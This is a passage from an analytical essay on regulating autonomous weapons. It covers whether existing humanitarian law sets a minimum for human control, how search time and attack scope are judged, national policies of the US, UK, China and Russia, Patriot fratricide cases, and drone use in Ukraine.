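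These substitutes solve only part of the problem. A timer or a battery that runs down stops a munition from killing someone days later, as a mine might. It does not protect refugees who reach the radar in the third hour of a nine-hour flight. The radar is still a military target and the munition still serves its original purpose, but the attack may have become disproportionate. The ICRC deals with this danger through separate limits on time, place and situation, and the United States proposed a separate measure for redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement where feasible.

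The underlying principle is that a weapon should be able to attack only within the time and area for which someone can vouch for its attacks. The ICRC's position paper sets out a demanding version, requiring commanders to ensure that every possible strike will comply with IHL, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. A commander with a reliable link to the weapon can allow a longer search because she can act on what she learns. Without a link, she must choose a search short and confined enough to assess in advance. The desert munition meets this standard, but a Harpy on a nine-hour flight with no way to call it back would fail it over most inhabited land. The principle would therefore rule out some uses even though it does not require an off switch.

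The principle also limits how far a State can use "feasible" as an excuse. A State that builds a munition without a communications link has chosen to make deactivation infeasible. If the text contained only a duty to deactivate where feasible, that choice would release the State from the duty. Under the principle, however, the State could permit the munition only a shorter search.

### The argument in five steps

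The case for a common baseline can now be set out as an argument:

1. The control that an autonomous weapon needs varies with the weapon, its target and the setting.
2. Control can be appropriate only to some end, so States must state that end for all cases.
3. Existing law does not state it precisely enough.
4. If States fill the gap singly, their answers will diverge and may weaken.
5. So States that want control to constrain anyone must agree on a baseline.

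The examples of the frigate, the radar hunter and the drones in the town support the first premise, which few delegations dispute. The third premise is a legal claim, which Israel rejects because it considers current IHL sufficient for any autonomous weapon. The fourth is a prediction about how governments behave. Even if the third and fourth premises are true, the second premise and the step to the conclusion need further support.

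#### Appropriate to what?

The first half of premise 2 is hard to deny. One operator supervising the twenty drones over the town might be an appropriate level of control for finding vehicles quickly with few staff, but far too little for noticing an ambulance. If a government calls its control "appropriate" without naming an aim, no one can check the claim.

The second half does not follow so easily, because each use of a weapon could need control for some purpose without one purpose covering every use. On the frigate, the main purpose might be to protect friendly aircraft, and in the town it might be to protect civilians and soldiers who are surrendering.

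The premise can be repaired by reading "the end" as a short list of purposes that always count, even if some make no difference in a given case. The captain has to consider civilians too, though at sea she may be able to do so quickly because there are none nearby. The premise rules out letting a State choose its purpose afresh for each weapon, since it could then choose military convenience in the town.

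An experienced commander may often recognise inadequate control without a statement of purpose, but other governments would then have nothing against which to check her judgement. That matters because the dispute in Geneva is about what States can expect of one another.

In practice, the delegations have already accepted a common purpose. The Chair's draft opened the relevant paragraph by stating that control and human judgement are needed to uphold compliance with the law. Israel and Norway both kept that idea in their proposed wording, although they disagreed about much of what followed. A State can therefore accept premise 2 and still argue that IHL already provides the whole baseline.

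The disagreement is over whether the only purpose of human control is compliance with IHL. Panama also wanted human control so that someone would be legally responsible for a violation. The ICRC argued in its 2024 submission that killing people through a machine process undermines human dignity. If compliance is the only purpose, a weapon that could reliably recognise combatants, including those who were wounded or surrendering, might in principle attack people without further human approval. The dignity objection would still apply to such a weapon, however accurate its recognition.

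#### Does the conclusion follow?

As it stands, the argument for a common baseline applies only to States that want control to constrain someone. Russia would leave the forms and methods of control to each State, and the argument gives it no reason to change its mind. Many States do want constraint, however. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the ICRC's statement after the Review Conference, in which the organisation counted 163 States supporting a General Assembly committee resolution that calls for negotiations on an instrument.

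A government can constrain its own forces through national policy, at least until it changes the policy, so "constrain anyone" is also too strong. But a government acting alone cannot constrain other governments or give them a promise they can rely on. The agreement need not include every State, since a baseline among willing States would still bind them to one another.

The argument has two further gaps. It assumes that national answers will not converge reliably enough without an agreement, although armed forces might copy one another's manuals or allies might insist on compatible procedures. It also assumes that the baseline States can actually get is better than none. A minimum agreed by consensus could fall below what careful armed forces already do, and governments might then treat it as permission to do less. For example, if a text allowed unsupervised weapons wherever supervision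 was inconvenient, a State that now supervises nearly all of its weapons could supervise fewer and still claim to meet the international minimum. The second gap seems more serious, because the effect of a baseline depends on how the text is drafted, and a good argument for having one does not guarantee that it will be drafted well.

With those two assumptions added, it follows that States that want to constrain one another need to agree on at least one requirement that covers every autonomous weapon. Such a requirement almost automatically creates one kind of redline, since nobody may use a weapon that can never meet it. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people does not follow from this argument and needs its own reasons. The ICRC itself presents the ban as an addition to existing IHL. The argument also does not require a treaty, since States could put a common baseline in a political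 declaration. Whether they should make it binding depends on how far they trust one another to keep an unenforceable promise. Under the new mandate, the experts may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

### Whether a standard without thresholds is empty

A sceptic might accept all this but still doubt that a common requirement without figures is worth having, since each State could interpret it as it likes. That was also part of the US objection to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

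Numerical limits would not easily solve the problem. A one-hour cap on every search would be needlessly short over an empty ocean and much too long above a street where a school is about to let out. Kennedy's example of the age of 21 has the same problem, but with autonomous weapons people could die when the rule produces the wrong result.

IHL already uses a standard of this kind. The proportionality rule does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage would justify. Ukraine reminded the GGE that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had developed the test of a reasonable military commander to help apply the law. Reasonable commanders will disagree about hard cases, but none would destroy an apartment block to kill one sentry. A requirement to anticipate and limit effects would likewise settle the clear cases. A commander who released a weapon over a city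 for nine hours without knowing what would cause it to fire would violate the requirement. In less clear cases, a commander would at least have to explain which measures limited the effects and why she thought them sufficient.

The sceptic's complaint succeeds against "appropriate control" with no stated end, because a commander cannot explain how her control serves an end that nobody has stated. It also partly applies to any standard in war. Kaplow's standards get much of their content from the courts or officials who apply them after the event, but no independent court examines most attacks, and the State that used the weapon holds most of the evidence. States therefore have good reason to combine the standard with a few requirements that leave less to judgement, such as a prohibited target profile or a compulsory time limit whose length the commander chooses.

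## Whether existing humanitarian law already supplies the minimum

The third premise of the argument for a common baseline was that existing law does not state precisely enough what human control is for. Governments that reject this premise usually hold that IHL already limits autonomous weapons and that States only need to apply it.

Whether they are right depends partly on what "not precise enough" means. It can mean that a rule covers the question but leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it, as the proportionality rule does. It can also mean that no rule answers the question, in which case reading the treaties more carefully won't help. States can accept general rules, and much of IHL consists of them. A missing rule is a bigger problem for anyone who claims that existing law supplies the minimum.

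### The case for leaving the law as it is

The main rules on attacks do not refer to particular technologies, so they cover weapons that nobody had foreseen when States agreed to the rules. In 2019 the CCW's parties confirmed that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. Armed forces already apply the general rules to missiles that they cannot recall after launch. A more detailed rule might also become outdated as sensors improve.

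Russia goes further and argues that autonomous weapons could improve compliance. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), quotes a Russian working paper that lists accuracy and speed among the weapons' advantages and says the weapons remove mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. This is plausible for some weapons in some places, but it is a claim about average performance, whereas the rules apply to each attack.

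The United States has tried to spell out what existing law requires. In 2023 it and several partners proposed draft articles based on IHL, and at the GGE's last session it said that the rules on attacks always require certain measures. On this view, the minimum already exists, and States mainly need to write down how it applies.

Türkiye stated a more guarded version of this position before the GGE adopted its 2026 report. According to the United Nations transcript, it understood the references to control and human judgement as not establishing "new legal standards beyond existing IHL". It took the word "must", which appears in several of the elements, to reflect obligations that each State already has. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that accepting the wording did not mean acknowledging it as settled customary law. It joined consensus on the text as a "technical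 reference".

The ICRC wants new binding rules, but its position paper gives these governments one of their better arguments. The ICRC says its recommendations are grounded in existing IHL and that a rigorous review of a new weapon should already lead a State to impose many of the proposed limits. A sceptic can fairly ask why States should negotiate limits that the law already contains.

The ICRC replies that States disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules, and that codifying a common understanding would make the law clearer and more certain. It also points to mines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The general ban on indiscriminate attacks was already in Additional Protocol I when States adopted a CCW protocol on mines in 1980. In 1996 they replaced it with a stricter version, which includes requirements to fence and monitor mined areas and limits on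 how long mines stay active. So States have decided before that the general rules needed more detail for weapons that go off without a further human decision.

The best evidence that States read the law differently comes from Boulanin and colleagues, who compared States' written positions and held a series of expert discussions in June 2020. Their study maps opinions but doesn't establish who is right, and some governments have since changed their positions. Disagreement doesn't prove that the law is unclear, because one side may be wrong. But so few attacks reach a court that a State's armed forces can follow a mistaken reading for years.

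### How predictable the weapon must be

Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot aim them at a military objective or cannot limit their effects as IHL requires. Whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature depends on its normal or expected use, not on a single attack.

The ICRC concludes that users must be able to understand, predict and explain what an autonomous weapon will do, since using it would otherwise amount to firing blind. It thinks a weapon that kept learning after activation and then applied force in ways its user had not foreseen would probably fail this test. It has a similar concern about complex swarms, because drones that react to one another can behave in ways that users can predict only as a range of probabilities.

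There is some agreement about extreme cases. Boulanin and colleagues cite Austria, Germany and Switzerland for the view that a weapon must not be able to exceed, through learning, the mission limits its commander has set. They found much less discussion of milder forms of learning, such as engineers retraining target-recognition software with new data between missions.

They also ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time could be lawful. The practitioners they consulted said there was no simple answer and that reviewers must judge each case. That seems right, because the same failure rate can describe very different weapons. If a munition overlooks one tank in twenty, the attacker wastes some fuel, but if one in twenty of the vehicles it attacks as tanks is actually a bus, it may kill dozens of people. States also disagree about what to compare the figure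 with. Some would accept a weapon that makes no more mistakes than soldiers do, while others think people should tolerate fewer errors from machines.

Existing humanitarian law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can predict, but it leaves reviewers to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable in other weapons.

### What counts as one attack

Most targeting rules regulate "attacks". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines these as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but does not specify when an attack begins or ends. This hardly matters with a rifle, which a soldier aims and fires within seconds, but an autonomous weapon may strike hours after someone activated it.

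The ICRC argues that each strike is an attack that begins at activation, because IHL requires people to assess whether an attack is lawful and they can do this only before activation. It adds that the CCW's amended mines protocol applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. In a 2019 working paper that Boulanin and colleagues quote, the United States said instead that activating a weapon might not be an attack at all, and that firing it once might be only part of one. Another possibility is that an attack begins when it directly endangers someone, but this could mean when the weapon is activated or when it selects a target. Several of these approaches are hard to apply to a munition that its crew activates at an airfield and that starts searching an hour later over another province.

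The ICRC's argument holds if one accepts its premise that people must make the legal assessment. A government that would let software do part of that assessment does not have to accept the conclusion.

What counts as a single attack affects how much civilian harm the law permits. At least ten States, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that attackers should judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. Suppose a commander sends six munitions against six radars, and a clinic stands beside one of them. If each strike counts separately, she must weigh the danger to the clinic against the value of destroying that radar alone. If the strikes form one attack on an air-defence network, destroying that radar may be worth much more, because leaving it intact could spoil the whole operation. The ICRC accepts the second calculation when the strikes are meant to destroy a single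 composite objective, but insists that the attack have defined limits. Otherwise a commander could count everything a weapon did in a week as one attack and use the total military advantage to justify almost any civilian harm.

Area poses a similar difficulty. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, and Additional Protocol I forbids attackers to bombard several clearly separate objectives in a town as if they were one. The ICRC concludes from the ban on indiscriminate attacks that a commander may not activate a weapon against troop carriers if she should expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, and that she may not activate it at all without knowing what else could trigger it. These requirements already rule out much careless use.

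Existing humanitarian law does not settle how large an area an autonomous weapon may search. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some States treat a defined zone of heavy fighting as a "kill box", where they presume any person or object is a legitimate target. Other States and civil society groups question whether a person's location can show that they are a combatant. It is also unclear whether one mission may cover several distinct targets if they belong to a larger objective. States seem to agree that a smaller area makes a weapon's effects easier to predict, but they have not said clearly how far a weapon may travel during an attack.

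### What the user must check, and until when

The rule on precautions comes closest to regulating how long a weapon may search. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, and to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm is excessive. The parties must also take constant care to spare civilians during military operations.

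The ICRC reads this rule strictly and says that a built-in feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy it. A commander also cannot choose an autonomous weapon and then defend herself by saying that it left her no time to intervene. The law may have required her to choose a weapon that allowed someone to stop the strike, if using one was feasible and would have reduced the civilian harm.

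Some States and experts argue that constant care and the duty to cancel require somebody to supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to intervene. Others answer that these duties require only what is feasible, and that a general duty to supervise could make ordinary fire-and-forget missiles unlawful. They add that automated air defences may sometimes be better than people at taking precautions. Boulanin and colleagues found that most discussion of timing started from the surroundings. On this approach, the assessment has to be made closer to the strike when the surroundings are more changeable or civilians are more likely to be there. This is sensible advice, but a commander can't tell from it when her assessment is too old to rely on.

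### One hour or nine

Suppose two States, A and B, both accept Article 57 and own the same type of radar-hunting munition. It can search for nine hours, and nobody can contact it after launch. Each State plans to use it over the same range of hills, where an enemy keeps moving a few radars. Just before launch, each sends a reconnaissance drone over the hills and finds no civilians within an hour's drive of any place where a radar could operate. Each estimates about a one-in-ten chance that civilians will have come close to a radar by the ninth hour.

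A's lawyers think the duty of constant care lasts until the strike. In their view, the survey verifies the targets only while its findings hold, and after an hour a family could have driven up to one of the radars. Since nobody can look again or call the munition back, they limit the search to one hour.

B's lawyers think the commander must do everything feasible at the time she decides to launch. She has surveyed the hills, and later checks are not feasible because the enemy would jam any communications link. The duty to cancel applies if a problem "becomes apparent", but the crew cannot learn of a problem once it has lost contact with its weapon. The lawyers think suppressing the radars justifies the risk to civilians, so they permit all nine hours.

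The two governments have the same rule, weapon and information, so better intelligence would not bring their limits together. If they agreed that the survey had to remain valid until the strike, they might still disagree over whether it stayed valid for fifty minutes or eighty. General rules routinely produce that kind of disagreement. Their actual limits, one hour and nine hours, differ because they disagree about whether the duty to verify continues after launch, which Article 57 does not expressly address.

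A's reading fits the purpose of the rule better than B's, which would let an attacker avoid the duty to cancel by making sure it learned nothing after launch. But B's reading is close to the reasoning that makes a missile lawful even though its crew cannot recall it, and a government that relies on such missiles will be reluctant to give up that reasoning.

### Whether a person has to judge at all

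The duties in Article 57 fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which most naturally means people. In 2019 the CCW's parties agreed on a guiding principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Neither text clearly settles how much of the assessment a responsible person may leave to a machine.

Boulanin and colleagues describe three readings of what IHL requires of people. Switzerland represents the view that IHL places its duties on States and human beings, so people must make the judgements the rules require. On a second reading, for which the study cites papers by Israel, Russia and the United States, IHL is mainly concerned with preventing unlawful effects, and it matters less whether a person or a machine prevents them. The study cites Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom for a position in between, that people alone are responsible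 but may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where this reduces unlawful harm.

The two views would have different practical results if software could reliably tell a tank from a tractor and recognise when a strike would endanger people nearby. A government that cares only about effects could then let the weapon work without supervision, but however good the software became, a government that thinks the law requires human judgement could not.

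The rules also leave open whether one person must make the whole judgement. An engineer might define the target profile, a planner might draw the search area and an officer might order the launch. Some States want a single commander to answer for the combined result, while others think people along the chain of command can share the judgement. Sharing it reflects how armed forces work, but the engineer, planner and officer may each assume that another has checked whether tractors in the area match the profile.

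The 2026 elements require control and human judgement. The United States also told the GGE's last session that people must apply the rules through a responsible chain of command, which suggests that it has moved towards the middle position or was closer to it than the study implies. But Türkiye accepted the elements' requirement on the understanding that it adds nothing to IHL. If other governments do the same, one that thinks IHL regulates only effects could accept the requirement without asking anything new of its commanders, and the dispute over what IHL means would remain unsettled.

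### What a weapon review can settle

A government might answer that it settles these questions when it reviews a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. These reviews matter more for autonomous weapons than for most others, because designers make choices that commanders used to make. For example, a commander in the field cannot fix a sensor that fails to distinguish an army lorry from a farm lorry.

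Article 36 does not prescribe how to carry out a review. Each State follows its own procedure, with no agreed standards or international oversight, and governments mostly keep the results to themselves. Boulanin and colleagues noted in 2021 that relatively few States were known to conduct reviews regularly. Other governments therefore often cannot tell whether a review took place or which uses it approved. In its statement, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the 2026 report requires States to share source code or training data, which shows how sensitive such information is.

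States disagree on which rules to apply when they review a weapon. The Netherlands considers the rules on attacks relevant. The United States has said that these rules do not necessarily determine whether a weapon is lawful, because most weapons have some lawful use and the user is responsible for keeping to it. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that reviewers can neatly separate the lawfulness of an autonomous weapon from the lawfulness of its use, since its software already contains part of the targeting assessment. They recommend that reviewers also consider the rules on attacks, which seems right for that reason.

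Getting adequate evidence is also difficult. Some States think a reviewer may rely on documents from the manufacturer or the exporting country, while the ICRC recommends independent information. Smaller armed forces may be unable to afford independent tests. Computer simulations can cover many more situations than these tests, but they leave out any that their designers didn't anticipate.

Software updates raise the question of when a weapon is new. The ICRC says that a State must repeat the review if a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks its targets. This rule is harder to apply when retraining makes the recognition software better at finding tanks in snow but slightly worse at recognising ambulances. The GGE did not settle the matter. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States said that the group had lacked the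 time to agree on when and how States should review modified systems. France listed reviews of modified systems among the topics missing from the report.

Reviewers sometimes approve a weapon only under certain conditions, which practitioners call a "yellow-lighted" review. State A's reviewer might approve the radar-hunting munition for searches of up to an hour, while State B's might approve it for as long as its fuel lasts. Both States would have complied with Article 36, possibly without knowing that their limits differed. A careful review can help a State apply its own reading of the law more consistently, but it cannot reconcile that reading with those of other States.

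Legal advisers can help with circumstances a reviewer cannot foresee, such as a road through a particular valley. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to make advisers available to commanders when necessary. But States place advisers at different levels of command and disagree about whether a commander should be able to consult one after launch.

States not party to Additional Protocol I have no duty under Article 36. They are still bound by customary law, which States generally consider to include the main rules on attacks, but whether custom also requires weapon reviews remains disputed. Türkiye said that each State should conduct the reviews mentioned in the 2026 report in accordance with its own obligations. The report's "must" could therefore require one State to review a weapon but not another. Some States review weapons without a treaty obligation to do so. The United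 States, for example, set up its procedure in 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted. Such a State can change its procedure without breaching a treaty obligation.

### General rules and missing ones

Defenders of existing law have a good answer to the third premise as it is worded. Apart from the separate dispute over human dignity, IHL does establish the purpose of control, which is to let users comply with the rules on attacks. However, it often does not settle when control is good enough. The premise should be reworded to make that point instead. It then holds, though more strongly for some questions than for others.

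The case for defining a new minimum is weakest where existing law is simply general. Commanders can work with a rule that requires reasonably predictable effects, as they already do with proportionality. States could narrow their remaining differences by comparing how they apply such rules. The United States has proposed voluntary exchanges of this kind, and it told the preparatory meeting that the GGE still needs to elaborate how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons. That position is compatible with opposing new obligations, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the application of the rules is already clear.

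The premise is much stronger where the law gives little or no guidance. No rule determines when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, or which software updates require a new review. The texts offer some support for the views that precautions continue until the strike and that a person must make the legal judgement, but not enough to persuade all governments.

A defender of existing law could argue that IHL never leaves a case wholly unregulated, because the Martens Clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no treaty applies. Human Rights Watch relies on the clause to argue that attacks without sufficient human control are unacceptable. But Boulanin and colleagues report that States and experts disagree about whether it is a source of law or only moral guidance, and about whose conscience counts.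 The clause is therefore unlikely to settle governments' disagreement about when an attack begins.

So existing law supplies part of a minimum, and States can explain its general rules further without creating obligations. Türkiye's position is harder to maintain on the questions the law leaves unanswered. If States chose one answer in a text, they would add a standard for any State that had relied on another, even if everyone called it a clarification. If they agreed that a commander's verification must remain valid until the strike, for example, State B would have to give up most of its nine hours, and it would reasonably regard that as a new obligation.

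## What follows if each State sets its own minimum

State B had a respectable argument for its nine-hour search, and State A could not make it accept one hour. The fourth premise of the argument for a common baseline is that national answers will diverge and may weaken, so the two States are unlikely to settle on a similar limit by following their own readings and learning from experience. If they did, their disagreement might not matter much. National policies could also diverge without protecting people less, for example if some States set stricter limits than any treaty would.

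### The case for national minimums

A government may support human control and still want each State to set its own minimum. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but left its forms and methods to each State. A government knows its own weapons, how well it has trained its operators and how heavily an enemy is likely to jam its communications, which negotiators in Geneva mostly don't know. India told the same meeting that States "inhabit different security realities". A country that expects hundreds of drones and missiles in one night may reasonably accept more automatic defence than one that expects none.

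A State can also adopt its own policy before international talks begin. The United States issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, about a year before the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on the subject. A government can also correct a mistake in its own policy within months, whereas a single State can block a correction to a CCW text.

Good national rules may also spread. Under the US directive, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" is a specific target group, but a general class, such as one model of tank, is not. In 2026 the Chair of the GGE interpreted "specific group of targets" in almost the same way. The resemblance shows that one country's working definition can end up close to a shared one, though it does not prove that he took the idea from the United States.

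India wanted the GGE to discuss how governments apply the 2026 elements and the earlier guiding principles at home, and to exchange best practices. The United States also favored voluntary exchanges, which it thought would build confidence regardless of their other results. For example, if State A showed State B its data on how quickly traffic in the hills changes during a day, B might shorten its search without conceding anything about Article 57.

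Neither proposal rules out a common baseline, and the United States expected the exchanges to help States write an instrument. Russia's position depends much more on States producing good national rules on their own.

### Four national policies

The United States has the most detailed public policy of the major military powers. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies throughout the department, from weapon developers to the commanders who use the weapons, but excludes mines and cyber capabilities.

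In the United States, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions and, if it can't, will stop or request further operator input. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule is the United States' own answer to a question about modified systems that the GGE left open.

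Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including systems that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against objects while an operator supervises. Sauer's frigate would be exempt as long as it fired only at missiles. In urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the review for any other autonomous weapon, at the request of one of the officials who would have conducted it. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to disclose it. A weapon with a waiver must still meet the basic requirement of appropriate human judgment, but the senior officials do not have to check that it does.

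The meaning of that requirement is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term and no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon system. In 2026 another official claimed, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons as those that attack without further intervention by an operator and explains how to get them approved. Other governments can hardly rely on the rule if the department's own officials describe it so differently.

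The rule is also changing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on 24 July, so the 2023 requirements may not last. The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, so it does not clearly favour less control. It defines controllable as meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A munition that nobody can contact after launch might not meet that definition if it is read literally. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which other States will not be able to read.

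The United Kingdom's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets a broader requirement of "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, makes designated senior officers across the Ministry of Defence responsible for the safe use of AI. The ministry decides what involvement the context requires, so it has little need for an emergency waiver like the American one, and the 2022 statement does not include one.

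Britain's earlier policy shows how much a national definition can matter. Its 2017 military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which excluded practically every existing weapon. Under that definition, a promise never to build autonomous weapons would have placed almost no restriction on Britain. A House of Lords committee complained the following year that the definition differed from those of most other governments.

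China has set out its position mainly in papers for the GGE. In 2022 it proposed a category of unacceptable weapons with five features: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the task, they cannot be stopped once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Acceptable weapons stay under human control, comply with IHL and can be suspended by people at any time. No publicly known Chinese or Russian document lists, as the American directive does, who must approve an autonomous weapon and who may waive that approval. Both countries may have strict internal rules, but outsiders cannot check them.

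These policies would treat the radar-hunting munition that nobody can contact after launch very differently. The United States would require two senior reviews or a waiver, because the munition is built to attack rather than to defend a base or ship. The reviewers would ask whether nine hours matched the commander's intentions, which is different from asking whether nine hours is too long. Britain might count the limits set before launch as sufficient involvement. Under China's proposal, the munition isn't acceptable, because people can't suspend it at any time. But if a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the munition isn't unacceptable either, because it doesn't learn. It is unclear from Russia's public statements how it would treat the munition.

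All four governments say that people must keep some control or judgement, so they are less divided than they are usually described. They disagree, or are silent, about who must check that control and what happens when it is missing.

### Rules on paper

A State's armed forces may not follow even a detailed national policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The GAO asked ten officials about ten of more than 300 military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system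 after deployment.

The sample was small, at ten projects. Some were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which the GAO review's director distinguished from a formal instruction. The survey therefore does not show that anyone fielded a weapon in breach of Directive 3000.09, but it does show how a requirement can weaken without being repealed. The office that helps staff learn the principles was authorised to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026.

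Limits in private contracts can also depend on national policy. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI reached an agreement with the US defense department that reportedly bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department stopped requiring human control for some weapon, and no law or regulation required it, the limit would no longer apply to that weapon, even though the contract had not changed.

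### How practice gives control its meaning

The political scientist Ingvild Bode has argued, with several co-authors, that militaries can settle what human control means without announcing a standard. Her 2018 article with Hendrik Huelss, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations*, suggests that norms can come from practice as well as from public debate. Engineers design a system that leaves certain tasks to people, and armed forces train crews to perform them. Over time, this division of work comes to look normal, and governments start to treat it as appropriate.

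Bode and Tom Watts examined this process in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They used open sources to catalogue the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems and studied cases in which such systems had shot down the wrong aircraft. They concluded that an operator has meaningful control over a particular attack only if she understands how the system reaches its decisions, understands the surrounding situation, and can question the system's output before acting on it. As automation increased, operators often lost at least one of these abilities but kept their formal role in the decision.

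The US Patriot system provides the clearest cases. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the battery lacked the communications to check with units that had more information. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

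A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The operator could have refused to fire, but only by disbelieving the computer with no independent information and almost no time.

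On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to draft the 2012 directive, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had been keeping its launchers on standby. The people in charge believed they would still decide whether to fire, but the system was set to fire automatically and launched after an order to make the launchers ready.

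These cases show that an operator can formally be in control but have very little actual control. They don't show how often this happens, because Bode and Watts studied failures, and investigators rarely write reports when a crew correctly rejects a false alarm. Open sources also describe a system's design better than they describe how crews use it.

It is harder to show that air-defence practice has lowered what States demand of other weapons. Singapore's air-defence example at the GGE was fair for interceptors, but Singapore used it to argue against wording that covered every autonomous weapon. Bode would expect a practice to spread in roughly this way, from a case where a small human role is defensible to cases where nobody has separately defended it.

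A State's practice can also improve. After the 2003 shootdowns, a task force of the US Defense Science Board criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and called for more operator involvement. But the dead were American and British airmen, so both governments had strong reasons to investigate and to publish some of what they found. Their incentive would have been weaker if a Patriot battery had killed villagers on the other side of the front, and their enemy would have had trouble obtaining the battery's records.

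### What current wars reveal

Public accounts of current wars contain much more information about drones than about who decides what they attack. *Defining Autonomy* (Bondar and Mande, 2026), an analysis of the war in Ukraine for the think tank CSIS, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. It also describes a typical strike by a small piloted drone as involving three to six people, including a commander who decides on the attack. The 80 per cent figure therefore measures how common drones are, and most of these strikes may still involve close human control.

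According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Reuters, 2026), Le Poidevin refers to AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. "Semi-autonomous" usually means that a person still selects the target, but such reports rarely establish how much time that person had to decide or what they could see.

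The evidence on fully autonomous attacks is worse. CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Later in the same analysis, CSIS states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements could be true only if they use different definitions, which CSIS does not supply. An observer could recover a V2U and examine its computer without learning whether an operator had approved its last attack. Likewise, Varella reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in its war on Iran, but this does not establish what the model did in any particular strike or how carefully people checked its work.

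The evidence of pressure to loosen human control is stronger than the evidence of a general decline in it. Jamming makes the military case for letting software finish an attack strongest on the most contested parts of a front, where people may also find it hardest to follow events. Competition adds to this pressure. The White House memorandum accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for appropriate human oversight. CSIS argues that the United States cannot learn as quickly as Russia by deliberating and should start experimenting now, though in exercises and with systematic evaluation. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

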